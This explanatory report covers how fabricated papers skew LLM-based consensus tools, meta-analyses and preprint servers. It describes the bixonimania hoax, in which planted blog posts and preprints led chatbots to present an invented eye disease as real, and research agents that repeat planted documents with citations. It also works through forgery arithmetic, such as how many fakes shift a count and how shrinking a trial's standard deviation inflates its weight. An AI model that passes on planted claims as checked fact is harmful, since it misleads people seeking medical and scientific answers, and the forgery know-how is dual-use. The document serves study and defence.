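Some academic search tools openly count the papers on each side of a yes-or-no question. They collect relevant papers, use a model to label each one as for or against, and report a share, such as 80% in favour. This share depends almost entirely on the number of papers on each side. A real trial with 5,000 patients and an invented one with 60 each count once, so every fabricated paper that the search returns changes the share.

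The obvious remedy is to give better papers more weight. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* on high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance at temperatures the standard theory can't explain. Physicists have argued for decades about what causes this.

The team started with 179,538 publications from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited tenth from each year, 17,937 in all. GPT-5-mini then scored each paper from 0 to 5 for its support of nine possible mechanisms of superconductivity. Only 5,446 papers supported any of them. Three mechanisms dominated the raw totals: antiferromagnetic fluctuations, interactions between electrons and crystal vibrations, and strong interactions among electrons. But most of the literature is about cuprates, a family of copper-based materials, so the totals mostly reflect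 opinion about cuprates rather than superconductors in general. The researchers therefore also broke the scores down by family.

A second analysis multiplied each paper's score by its citation count and by a factor that favours recently introduced methods. A paper with 1,000 citations counts 100 times as much as one with 10. If citations are equal, a method introduced in 2016 counts about 4.5 times as much as one from 1986.

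Support grew for explanations of cuprates based on waves in the density of electric charge, and for explanations of heavy-fermion materials based on another kind of magnetic fluctuation. For superconductors made of a single element, support moved away from crystal vibrations and towards the alternatives. That last change is hard to see as an improvement, because crystal vibrations have been the textbook explanation for such materials since 1957. The formula gives more weight to papers that are highly cited and use new methods, but researchers don't need to write new papers to support a correct explanation from the 1950s.

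Weighting a count by citations would protect it from fakes that nobody cites. It does less against paper mills, since suspect papers in cancer journals had unusually many citations. Cheng and colleagues warn that citations don't establish truth, and their method can't tell an approving citation from a critical one. Their scores changed little when they reworded the instructions and somewhat more when they switched models. Stable scores are reassuring about the software, but their accuracy is unknown because there is no agreed answer to compare them with.

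### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, led the best-known demonstration of how a false paper reaches a chatbot. She was teaching students where language models get their information, and she told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that few of them understood it. So she and her team invented a disease, bixonimania, which supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens, and left traces of it online. The name was a deliberate clue, because "mania" is a psychiatric term that no eye doctor would use.

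The team first published two posts on the blogging site Medium, starting in March 2024. It then put two papers on the server Preprints.org under an invented researcher's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, which translates roughly as "lying loser". *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) appeared on 26 April and put the prevalence at about 1 in 90,000. *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) followed on 6 May and described a randomised trial.

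Anyone who read the trial would have known it was a joke. Its participants were "fifty made-up individuals" with skin types Q and Z, on a scale that runs from I to VI. Its "blue" light had wavelengths from 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red. The paper listed funding from the University of Fellowship of the Ring and the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, which it thanked for "its work in advanced trickery". But the abstract of *Bixonimania* contains few of these jokes and reports the usual p-values. Three of the paper's nine references, dated 2023 and 2024, name the disease in their titles, so the paper supplied its own supporting literature.

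Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports the chatbots' answers about bixonimania. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini said that excessive exposure to blue light causes it, and OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* quotes another answer, which repeated the figure of 1 in 90,000.

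Some of these answers came from questions that named bixonimania, which can lead a chatbot to treat it as real. Others came from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbot suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions, then bixonimania after she had ruled those out.

To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026) dates Copilot's answer to 13 April, 13 days before the first preprint went online, which complicates the usual account that fake papers fooled the chatbots. Unless Copilot was playing along with the question, it must have relied on the blog posts. It probably found them by searching the web, since four weeks is very little time for new text to get into a trained model. The experiment had no comparison disease that existed only in blogs, so it can't show how much the scholarly format added. Osmanovic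 Thunström was surprised that the preprints weren't filtered out. To Vima also cites Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School, who says that models are more likely to go along with false information when it resembles a medical study than a social media post.

In November 2024, the disease appeared in a peer-reviewed journal article, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024). The paper reported on 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in India. Patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. One sentence in the discussion called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, linked it to blue light, and cited the second preprint. Nothing in the paper suggests that the 250 patients were invented, but a search tool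 could now find the disease in a peer-reviewed article. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made chatbots present the disease as real with more confidence, though she hasn't published a measurement of the effect.

The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. A week later, *Nature* ran a feature on the experiment. On 10 April, the server withdrew the paper by Izgubljenovic and colleagues, which had been online for nearly two years, for "fabricated and non-authentic content".

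Chatbots have since improved on this question. In March 2026, Perplexity still described bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT said it was probably made up or a fringe idea. When Straight Arrow News tried again in April, Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT didn't mention it in answers about dark circles or itchy eyes, and all three said it wasn't real when asked directly. But by then, a search for the word would have found articles exposing the hoax. ChatGPT's answer in March is better evidence of progress, because it came before most of that coverage. A fair test of today's models would need a new invented disease that no journalist has written about.

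### Why an empty subject is the easiest target

Bixonimania had no real literature, so a search for the word could return only the handful of documents the team had written. Nothing contradicted them, because nobody publishes a study to report that an unheard-of disease doesn't exist. A model would therefore go wrong whether it weighed the number of sources or the agreement between them. It could have avoided the error only by judging the documents themselves, or by treating the disease's absence from every textbook as evidence.

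It would be much harder to make chatbots deny that a common blood-pressure drug works. The thousands of trials, guidelines and textbook chapters showing that it works would far outnumber two joke preprints, and developers have probably checked the answer.

Many practical questions fall between these cases. Blood pressure has a huge literature, but there may be only three papers on how one drug affects people with a particular rare disease. The only papers on a new supplement may come from its seller. To Vima reports that Osmanovic Thunström sees commercial promotion as one possible use of her method. A company could coin a name for a condition, describe it in a few papers and sell a cure for it.

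In 2026, researchers also tested deep research agents by planting false documents for them to find. The agents could repeat the planted claims in their reports with a citation, which makes the claims look checked. Agents that Gyevnár and colleagues supplied with poisoned datasets did much the same, even on well-studied subjects such as discrimination in hiring. Genuine research on a subject therefore gives some protection only if the agent consults it.

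### Evidence that models can weigh quality

The best evidence that models can do more than count comes from Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*. They collected 718 claims from five expert-maintained databases in molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics. A typical claim is that a certain object is a planet orbiting a certain star. The experts' records determined whether the correct verdict was support or refute, but a system could also answer that it was uncertain.

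Reading more documents did not necessarily improve agreement with experts. On 406 of the biology claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the experts 60.3% of the time after reading one abstract that experts had chosen. With five abstracts from an ordinary search, agreement fell to 52.2%. The model tended to answer "refute" when it merely found no clear support, so a poor search had the same effect as evidence against the claim.

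Ai and colleagues built ProClaim, a system that searches for papers, extracts the facts that bear on the claim, and stores each one in a file with its source and a label for whether it supports or contradicts the claim. A small separate program then checks whether the evidence is sufficient. If it isn't, ProClaim searches again, using the file as a guide. Across all 718 claims, ProClaim's answers matched the experts' 73% of the time, compared with 68% for the general-purpose agents Claude Code and Codex.

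The labelled facts account for much of the gain. On a sample of 200 claims, the researchers gave the same model the same papers in different forms. It reached 65% agreement from the abstracts, 70% from the full texts where available, and 77% from the labelled facts. Labelling evidence for and against a claim can therefore be useful, provided the model then weighs the labelled facts instead of reporting the share of papers in favour.

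The astronomy claims come closest to testing whether a system gives more weight to the quality of papers than to their number. About half of them concern planets that astronomers announced and later showed not to exist, so one good refutation should outweigh any number of earlier papers that assumed the planet existed. ProClaim agreed with the experts on 66% of the astronomy claims, and a rival system, FIRE, agreed on 70%. A method that searched once and then answered immediately agreed on 36%.

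However, some of the experts' verdicts are based on counts of papers. Claims from one of the biology databases were included as supported only if at least five papers agreed on them, so a system that counted papers accurately would do well on those claims.

The three models that Thelwall tested were also poor at judging a paper's quality from its text alone. In a follow-up, Thelwall asked them whether articles in eight journals contained clear errors of method. Two of the models reported such errors in most articles. Gemma 3 reported them in at least 97% of the articles in every journal, which is too many for its answers to help anyone choose between papers.

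Ai and colleagues did not plant any fabricated papers, so their results don't show how ProClaim would handle one. ProClaim would probably have extracted the second bixonimania preprint's claim that pigmentation rose by 15% in the group exposed to blue light, and labelled it as support.

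## How fabricated papers shift paper counts and pooled estimates

Researchers can summarize a literature by counting the papers that take each position and reporting the shares, or by combining the measured results into a single estimate, a method called meta-analysis. Shifting the count in a large literature takes many fabricated papers, but one fabricated trial can change a meta-analysis.

### Counting positions

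The best-known paper counts concern climate change. One from 2004 covered 928 abstracts. Three quarters accepted, explicitly or implicitly, that human activity is warming the planet, and none disagreed. John Cook's team rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 for *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013). About a third endorsed human-caused warming, 0.7% rejected it, and 66.4% took no position. The famous 97% figure is the share of endorsements among the 4,014 abstracts that took a position.

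Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, found 88,125 later papers in the Web of Science and rated a random 3,000. Of the 2,718 that were climate research, 845 endorsed human-caused warming, 4 rejected it and 1,869 took no position. Support is 99.5% among papers that took a position, or 99.85% if those that took none are counted as agreeing. Lynas and colleagues prefer the second figure, arguing that someone who doubted the cause would be unlikely to publish study after study of the effects without saying so.

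Rating abstracts takes judgement, and in the 2013 count, pairs of raters at first disagreed on a third of the endorsement ratings. *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016) objects that the study didn't test for systematic differences between raters or explain how it kept them independent. But Cook's team also asked authors to rate their own papers. The result was 97.2%, though only 14% of those contacted replied.

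Raters in both the 2013 and 2021 counts saw only titles and abstracts, so that an author's name or a journal's reputation couldn't sway them. A fabricated abstract would therefore have counted as much as a genuine one.

### How many fakes it takes

If S genuine papers support a claim and O oppose it, a forger needs S − O fabricated opposing papers to bring the measured share of supporting papers down to 50%. The table uses an illustrative cost of $50 to generate each fabricated paper, excluding journal fees.

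| Genuine literature | Fabricated opponents needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 papers, all supporting | 5 | $250 |
| 100 papers, 97 supporting | 94 | $4,700 |
| 88,000 papers, all supporting | about 88,000 | $4.4 million |

The bottom row roughly fits the climate literature if papers that take no position count as support. If they don't, scaling up the sample of Lynas and colleagues gives about 24,800 papers in favour and 120 against, so 25,000 fakes would be enough to put the papers against in the majority, at a cost of $1.2 million. A forger who only wants to create some doubt needs far fewer. In the literature of 100 papers, eight fakes lower support from 97% to 90%.

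These sums leave out how hard it is to get a fake counted. Cook's team and Lynas and colleagues searched only the Web of Science, so they would not have counted the climate paper with Grok 3 as first author or a PDF that appears only in Google Scholar. If the forger paid $788 for each paper in an indexed journal, one mill's median price for first authorship, 94 papers would cost about $74,000 and 88,000 papers would cost about $69 million, but five would still cost less than $4,000.

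Someone counting papers can also give little weight to those that nobody cites, or correct for papers that share a source. People would be suspicious of 94 new papers against an accepted claim, though perhaps not of five. Other evidence, such as surveys of scientists, would also contradict a distorted count, because fabricated papers can't change the answers that real scientists give. *Consensus on consensus*, by Cook, Oreskes and colleagues, reports six independent studies in which 90 to 100% of publishing climate scientists agreed that humans are causing recent warming.

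### One invented trial in a pooled estimate

A meta-analysis gives more weight to more precise results. In the simplest method, a trial's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to have shifted the result. Halving the standard error therefore quadruples the weight.

Suppose four genuine trials of a blood-pressure drug have 100 patients each. Each finds that the drug lowers pressure by 1 millimetre of mercury (mmHg) more than a placebo, with a standard error of 2 mmHg. Each trial has a weight of 0.25, for a total of 1. The pooled effect is 1 mmHg, with a 95% interval from −1 to 3 mmHg, so the drug may do nothing.

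A forger now adds an invented trial with 400 patients, an effect of 8 mmHg and a standard error of 1. Its weight is 1, equal to the combined weight of the four genuine trials, so the pooled effect is 4.5 mmHg, halfway between the genuine estimate of 1 and the invented 8. The interval runs from 3.1 to 5.9 mmHg, so the drug looks clearly effective.

Inventing data for 400 patients costs about the same as inventing data for 100, although treating 400 real patients costs far more than treating 100. A forger could also claim only 100 patients and get the weight of a 400-patient study in a pooled estimate by halving the standard deviation of the invented readings.

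Many analysts use a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ from trial to trial. When results disagree, the model weights the trials more equally and widens the interval. The table shows a standard version of this model applied to the same trials, and to an invented trial with a smaller effect.

| Trials pooled | Simple weighting, effect in mmHg (95% interval) | Random effects, effect in mmHg (95% interval) |
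|---|---|---|
| Four genuine trials | 1.0 (−1.0 to 3.0) | 1.0 (−1.0 to 3.0) |
| Plus an invented trial with an effect of 8 | 4.5 (3.1 to 5.9) | 2.6 (−1.1 to 6.3) |
| Plus an invented trial with an effect of 4 | 2.5 (1.1 to 3.9) | 2.3 (0.8 to 3.9) |

The random-effects model largely removes the influence of the fabricated trial with an extreme effect, because its result differs so much from the others. It does little to correct for the fabricated trial with a modest effect, which still makes a doubtful drug look effective.

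### Bad trials in real meta-analyses

In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials and 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from them. A systematic review uses a set method to search for all the studies of a question. The researchers repeated 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials. Removing the trials changed the direction of the pooled effect in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, its statistical significance in 16.0%, and both in 3.9%. Most of the meta-analyses had included only one retracted trial.

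Some of the changes Xu and colleagues found may come from having less data, since removing any trial from a small meta-analysis can change the result. They didn't remove sound trials for comparison. Not all the retracted trials were fabricated, either. About 71% had problems with their data, and 13% came from paper mills. But the study also misses bad trials that no journal has retracted. Earlier research gave mixed results. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* cites one study of 229 meta-analyses in which removing retracted papers made no significant difference, and another in which removing them altered more than half of 22 meta-analyses.

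The errors also reach doctors through guidelines. Xu and colleagues found 157 guideline documents that used evidence from 68 badly affected reviews. One of these reviews pooled eight trials on whether droperidol, an anti-sickness drug, causes dizziness, and journals have retracted all eight. A guideline that drew on this review described the safety of anti-sickness drugs as "well established".

Reviews are rarely corrected after a study they include is retracted, and Mo and colleagues cite a finding that only 5% of affected reviews were. More than a third of the reviews that Xu and colleagues found were published after at least one of their included trials had been retracted. *Research integrity within systematic reviews* describes a review on preventing falls whose authors kept a retracted study even after a referee pointed out the retraction, arguing that the study wasn't central to their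 conclusions.

A single trial can quickly affect pooled estimates, as happened with ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that some doctors promoted for COVID-19. One of the largest early trials reported over 90% fewer deaths, and it influenced all the meta-analyses in one prominent review, according to *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*. The trial had appeared only as a preprint, which the server withdrew in July 2021 because of plagiarism and anomalies in the data, as Cruciani recounts in *Correction*. The prominent review's authors later said that their results hardly changed without the trial, but they had also added three new studies to the reanalysis without saying so. In a different meta-analysis, removing two publications undid the finding that ivermectin reduced deaths. Better trials later found little or no benefit.

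A network meta-analysis compares two treatments using trials of each against a third, as well as any direct trials, so a bad trial can distort the estimate for two treatments it did not directly compare. Two such analyses in *Lancet* journals found that the antidepressant fluoxetine beat placebo in children and adolescents by 0.51 standard deviations, and major guidelines relied on them. A later analysis by Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care, put the advantage at 0.20.

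*A Re‐Appraisal of Three Network Meta‐Analyses to Explain the Discrepancy in Findings* (Lyus, Naudet and colleagues, 2026) traced the difference to a trial of 40 patients in Iran, published in 2006. The trial had no placebo group. It compared fluoxetine with an older drug, nortriptyline, and reported an advantage for fluoxetine of more than four standard deviations, which is unheard of for antidepressants. Other trials had found nortriptyline about as good as placebo, so in the network this counted as indirect evidence that fluoxetine was far better than placebo. Without the trial, the two estimates fell to 0.26 and 0.29.

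The trial's numbers also conflict. The advantage calculated from patients' final scores is 0.93 standard deviations, less than a quarter of the advantage calculated from changes in their scores. Lyus and colleagues call the trial untrustworthy but don't claim that it was fabricated. The trial's authors never answered the researchers' emails, and the *Lancet* journals decided that no action was needed.

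### Checking trials before pooling them

Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025), in *INSPECT-SR*, present a tool for finding such trials before they enter a review. More than 130 specialists helped to choose its 21 checks, which fall into four areas:

- **Notices:** whether a journal has retracted the trial or published a warning about it, or about the team's other work.
- **Conduct:** whether the trial had ethical approval and timely registration, and whether the team could plausibly have recruited so many patients with the resources it describes.
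- **Text and figures:** whether any of them are copied, manipulated or incompatible with the study.
- **Results:** 11 checks for problems such as impossible averages, implausible dropout numbers, statistical errors and group sizes that don't fit the method of randomisation.

The reviewer rates each area as raising no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns. No fixed number of failed checks determines the rating, but the whole trial should normally be rated no better than its worst area. The reviewer should exclude trials with serious concerns and run the analysis both with and without trials with some concerns. Lyus and colleagues applied a preliminary version of this assessment to the fluoxetine trial and found serious concerns in its results.

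Wilkinson and colleagues stress that the tool is not a test for fraud, because an honest mistake can ruin a trial too. Users took a median of 45 minutes to assess each trial. Two people should assess each trial independently, so a review of 11 trials would take more than 16 person-hours, excluding time spent contacting authors.

A forger can also read the checklist and invent data that pass its arithmetic checks. Wilkinson and colleagues expect the checklist to catch many more fakes than it helps to create, but they consider it an open question whether forgers using language models could evade it.

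Strict checks can also remove genuine evidence. *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Weibel, Meybohm and colleagues, 2026) applied a related tool to 206 reports of COVID-19 trials, and only 57 passed. It excluded 59 reports, 51 for late or missing registration and eight for retraction, but none for implausible results. Another 79 remained unresolved, mostly because details about ethical approval were missing, and 11 turned out not to be randomised trials.

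Using only the trials that passed the integrity checks changed the interpretation of 9 of 20 meta-analyses. The estimates mostly became less precise, and few changed direction. Conventional risk-of-bias ratings were similar whether or not a trial passed, so they can't replace integrity checks. But integrity is hard to judge. When two assessors rated the plausibility of the same trial's results, they disagreed about half the time. In an earlier test of possible checks for INSPECT-SR, *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks*, reviewers had concerns about roughly a third of 95 trials but acknowledged that they might have been too sceptical.

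### Studies that never appear

Publication bias can make a literature misleading even when none of its papers are fabricated. Journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones, and researchers often don't write up negative results at all. Suppose 100 teams test a claim, and 20 find support for it while 80 don't. If all 20 supporting studies are published but only 8 of the others are, 71% of the published papers support the claim. If all 100 studies were published, a forger would have to add 180 fabricated supporting papers to produce the same share.

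Publication bias also reduces the number of fake papers a forger needs. Raising the share of supporting studies to 90% would take 700 fakes in the complete record but only 52 in the published one.

*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) examines how this bias affects automated research systems. It defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses reported as successful minus the share that are true or hold up when other teams repeat the work. If 92% of published psychology hypotheses look successful and 36% replicate, the gap is 56 percentage points. Chauhan's estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 60 and 35 points. All three estimates are rough, and a failed replication doesn't prove that a hypothesis is false. Still, a system that learns from such a literature will overestimate how often ideas work.

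An AI system that searches, summarizes and reviews papers may amplify bias in the literature. A search for a hypothesis tends to return abstracts that support it, a language model turns this mixed evidence into a confident story, and an automated reviewer scores confident stories higher. Chauhan assigns these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which together multiply the bias by 2.18. Nobody has measured these multipliers in a working system, so the direction of the effect is plausible but its size is unknown.

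Chauhan also describes "ghost evidence", which can accumulate without any fabrication when several AI systems draw on the same one-sided literature, support the same false hypothesis and cite one another as independent sources. Chauhan's main remedy is a database of failed and negative studies that AI systems can search. This would help with publication bias, but forgers could add invented failures unless somebody checked the entries.

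### Which questions are most fragile

Small literatures are the easiest to distort, and even large fields consist mostly of small literatures on specific questions. The typical meta-analysis in Xu and colleagues' collection had only six or seven trials. The odds that removing retracted trials would reverse the direction of an effect were 2.6 times as high in meta-analyses with 10 trials as in those with 20 or more. Removing retracted trials reversed the direction in 11.6% of meta-analyses of side effects, compared with 8.0% of those of benefits.

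New questions also have few published studies, and nobody has had time to repeat the first ones. If the question is urgent, as with ivermectin in 2021, doctors may act on a preprint before anyone has examined its data.

Companies that profit from a scientific claim have a reason to pay for fabricated papers supporting it. A company whose supplement has five critical papers against it could match them with five fabricated favorable ones for $250, or for about $4,000 at paper-mill prices. Either amount is very little to spend on marketing a product.

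Even a large literature can be vulnerable in a political dispute, because a campaign can succeed without changing the majority view. If 100 fabricated sceptical papers had entered the literature that Lynas and colleagues examined, measured support would have fallen only from 99.5% to 99.1%. But the team found just 31 sceptical papers in total, even after a separate keyword search for them, so 100 more would let a campaigner present a list four times as long.

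## Screening manuscripts and raising the cost of submitting them

Journals and preprint servers find it very hard to remove fabricated papers after publication, so many now try to stop them at submission. They can look for signs that a machine wrote the text, or they can make submitting more expensive, slower or riskier.

### What text detectors measure

A text detector scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a manuscript. Most detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of human and machine text. Others measure how predictable each word is, because models tend to choose more predictable words than people do.

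Excess-word methods estimate how much of a literature shows a language model's influence, without judging individual papers. Suppose that, based on the years before ChatGPT, we would expect 20% of abstracts to contain at least one of a set of words that chatbots favour, such as "delve", but 30% do. Then at least 10% of abstracts contain such a word because of some new influence, presumably chatbots. A related method also uses samples of machine-written text. If a word appears in 2% of human-written sentences, 12% of machine-written ones and 4% of those in this year's papers, machines probably wrote about 20% of the sentences in this year's papers.

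Nee and colleagues cite one estimate that language models had modified about 22% of text in computer science by September 2024, and another that at least 10% of PubMed abstracts from that year showed signs of their use. In 7.3 million full texts from four large publishers, the share of text with some influence from a model rose from about 12% in 2023 to 57% in 2025. They also cite a study of 5,114 journals that found similar trends in AI writing whether or not a journal had a policy on it.

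These methods measure AI writing rather than fabrication. If 200 of 10,000 papers were fabricated, and language models helped write 90% of the fabricated papers and 57% of the honest ones, a perfect detector of AI writing would flag 180 fabricated papers and 5,586 honest ones. A flagged paper would have about a 3% chance of being fabricated, compared with 2% for a paper picked at random.

Suppose a detector responded to fabrication itself, caught 90% of fabricated papers and wrongly flagged only 1% of honest ones. If 200 of 10,000 papers were fabricated, it would flag 180 fakes and 98 honest papers, so about a third of the flagged papers would be honest. If only 20 were fabricated, the same detector would flag 18 fakes and about 100 honest papers. Reference checkers and forensic tests of data look for something closer to fabrication, but their false alarms also outnumber the fakes they catch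 when fakes are rare.

False alarms also fall more heavily on people writing in a second language, who often rely on common words and stock phrases that a detector can mistake for a model's prose. Suppose half of the 9,800 honest papers come from such authors, and the detector wrongly flags 1.8% of theirs and 0.2% of the rest. It still wrongly flags only 1% of honest papers overall, but 88 of those 98 papers come from second-language authors. Even a detector that never mistook human text for a machine's would flag these authors more often, because they have the most to gain from using a model to help with their English.

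arXiv's own rules may add to the problem. It used to accept papers in any language with an English abstract, but Physics Today reports that it now requires a full English version. Only about 1% of submissions are not in English. An author who uses a language model for the translation ends up with text that a detector ought to flag, even if the research is sound.

### When faking costs almost nothing

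When a fake costs almost nothing to produce, the risk of punishment has to do most of the deterring. Let R again be the reward for a paper, c the cost of faking it, F the penalty and p the chance of being caught and punished. A forger who cares only about money will stop if

p ≥ (R − c) / F.

With a reward of $1,000, a cost of $50 and a penalty worth $10,000, the chance of being caught must be at least 9.5% to eliminate the expected profit from forgery. This assumes that the forger keeps the reward after being caught. If the university takes it back, a chance of about 8.6% is enough.

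| Cost of the fake | Penalty | Chance of being caught needed to deter a $1,000 fake |
|---|---|---|
| $900 | $10,000 | 1% |
| $50 | $10,000 | 9.5% |
| $50 | $1,000 | 95% |
| $50 | $500 | No chance is high enough |

When a convincing fake cost $900 to make, a 1% risk of being caught was enough to deter it. Now that fakes are cheaper, journals must catch nearly ten times as many to deter them. The last row applies to people with little to lose, such as those who submit under an invented name. They would profit even if editors caught every fake after paying out the reward.

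Real enforcement looks weak by comparison. By The Decoder's figures, publishers had corrected, retracted or otherwise dealt with only 1.6% of the papers in which Topaz and colleagues found fabricated references. If a forger faced the same 1.6% risk, the penalty would have to be worth about $59,000 to deter a $1,000 fake.

The 1.6% figure is the share of papers on which publishers acted after an audit had flagged them, which is different from a forger's risk. A forgery may never be noticed, which would make the true risk lower. But the risk could also be higher, because some of the flagged papers were only weeks old and publishers may still act on more of them. Many of the flagged papers probably report real research by authors who failed to check a chatbot's references, and editors might pursue an invented trial harder than a false reference. A correction also costs an author far less than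 $10,000.

Retractions of suspected paper-mill papers are a better guide, though still a rough one. Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected papers that Richardson and colleagues could trace. If journals retract the same share of all reported fakes, people would have to spot and report a third of all fakes for the overall risk of retraction to reach 9.5%. Most experts think the great majority of mill papers go unnoticed.

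### arXiv's new rules

arXiv has changed its rules four times since October 2025. The first change concerned computer-science papers that report no new results and so need no experiments. On 31 October 2025, *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that survey articles, which review earlier work, and position papers, which argue for a view, must pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them. 404 Media quotes arXiv's explanation that it was receiving hundreds of review articles, and that language models had made such papers "fast and easy to write". arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of an old rule.

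The rule shifts screening to journals and conferences, whose reviewers are overloaded too. It also delays honest authors by months, which matters most to students who need a publication before applying for jobs. Authors at rich universities have other options. In response to the rule, the Stanford Digital Repository offered Stanford's computer scientists a place to post these papers and get a permanent identifier immediately.

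The second change made it harder for newcomers to post. Until January 2026, a university email address was often enough. Since 21 January, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Jones, 2026). Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones, a journalist, that the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish.

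Someone with a supervisor can get an endorsement by asking a colleague, but an independent researcher may have to write to strangers. *Open Letter* (2026), by one such researcher, proposed letting people without an endorser make a provisional submission for arXiv to review. According to the letter, arXiv did not engage with the proposal, and after the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". This is one side of a dispute, but it shows how the rule can disadvantage a person without connections.

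Endorsement has not stopped new authors from posting in bulk, at least in mathematics. Nee and colleagues counted authors who posted at least five papers between January and August but none in the same months of the previous two years. They found 90 in 2025 and 267 in 2026, even though the new rule applied for most of the 2026 period. The increase might have been larger without the rule, and a newcomer can still appear on a paper that an established co-author submits. Newcomers made up only 12% of authors with five or more papers. The rule does not affect the other 88%, because anyone who has already posted in a field needs no endorsement there.

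### A year's ban for unchecked text

On 14 May 2026, arXiv announced its third change, a one-year ban for authors who submit text from a language model without checking it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computing section, gave hallucinated references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers, as examples of sufficient evidence that the text wasn't checked. He argued that if authors didn't check the model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper" (Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026).

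Dietterich said that after a ban, authors would have to get each paper through peer review before posting it. But arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv imposes this condition only in some cases and typically lifts it after three peer-reviewed papers. arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and readers' complaints.

The ban should work better against carelessness than against fabrication, because an author gains little by being careless. Suppose that checking the references takes $100 worth of an author's time, that an unchecked list has a one in five chance of containing a false reference, and that a year's ban would cost the author $5,000. Checking is then worth the time if arXiv catches and bans at least one offender in ten. A forger has more to gain, and can run the references through a checker and submit invented results with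 an accurate list.

Even one in ten may be hard to reach. Reese Richardson, who studies research fraud, told Times Higher Education that thousands of arXiv manuscripts a year contain hallucinated references, and that staff would have to judge every case and answer appeals. If arXiv pursues only a few of them, he argued, authors have little reason to change. Anna Abalkina welcomed the ban as a measure that mainly targets paper mills and gives legitimate authors a right of appeal.

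arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be on the paper. A student can therefore lose a year because a senior colleague pasted in a bad reference. Sigurðsson said that arXiv would not suspend a team of thousands, and would instead let the collaboration identify and discipline the person who posted the paper. Small teams have no such protection.

A fair test of the ban would compare the share of arXiv papers with false references before and after May 2026. Total submissions can't be used for this test because an author who checks the references still submits the paper. Any detection method will need frequent replacement. Sigurðsson said that tools are available but take a lot of work to test and install, and are useful only for a short time because models improve and authors adapt.

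### Two papers a month

The fourth change, in effect since 1 October 2026, limits each person to two new submissions per calendar month. arXiv's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets. The Insider quotes Dietterich as saying that a fairly small share of authors send in many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. For this reason, rejected papers count towards the limit.

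In October, the first month of the limit, arXiv received 42,152 submissions, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September. One month of data isn't enough to tell how many papers would have arrived without the limit, but the effect is probably small. The limit allows 16 papers in eight months, and fewer than one in 200 mathematicians on arXiv posted even ten between January and August. Nee and colleagues found that 17% more people posted mathematics papers in those months than a year earlier, and that 82% more posted at least five. Most of the people who posted at least five posted fewer than ten.

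The limit also applies only to the person who uploads the paper. An astrophysicist predicts on the blog telescoper (2026) that large collaborations will get around it by having different co-authors submit, which somebody working alone can't do. A month before the limit began, Nee and colleagues recommended that platforms make allowances for large collaborations and for sets of linked results. They also recommended concentrating checks on new or unusually prolific submitters and monitoring automated screening for differences between languages, institutions and countries.

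Smaller servers have fewer options. engrXiv's *wrap of 2025* (2025) reports that the engineering server, which relies on volunteer moderators and $500 annual contributions from institutions, now declines roughly half of its submissions. Cohen (2026), director of the social science server SocArXiv, writes that it turned away most papers about AI for around three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators. This reduced the load but excluded good papers on the subject along with bad ones. openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) reports no comparable flood in biology and medicine so far, although AI-assisted submissions are rising.

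### Fees and deposits

arXiv doesn't charge authors, and a fee might seem an obvious way to make spam unprofitable. The trouble is that a flat fee adds the same amount to the cost of an honest paper and a fake one. Suppose again that a paper is worth $1,000 to its author, and that an honest one costs $600 to produce and a fake $50. A fee of $500 turns the honest author's gain of $400 into a loss of $100, while the forger still makes $450.

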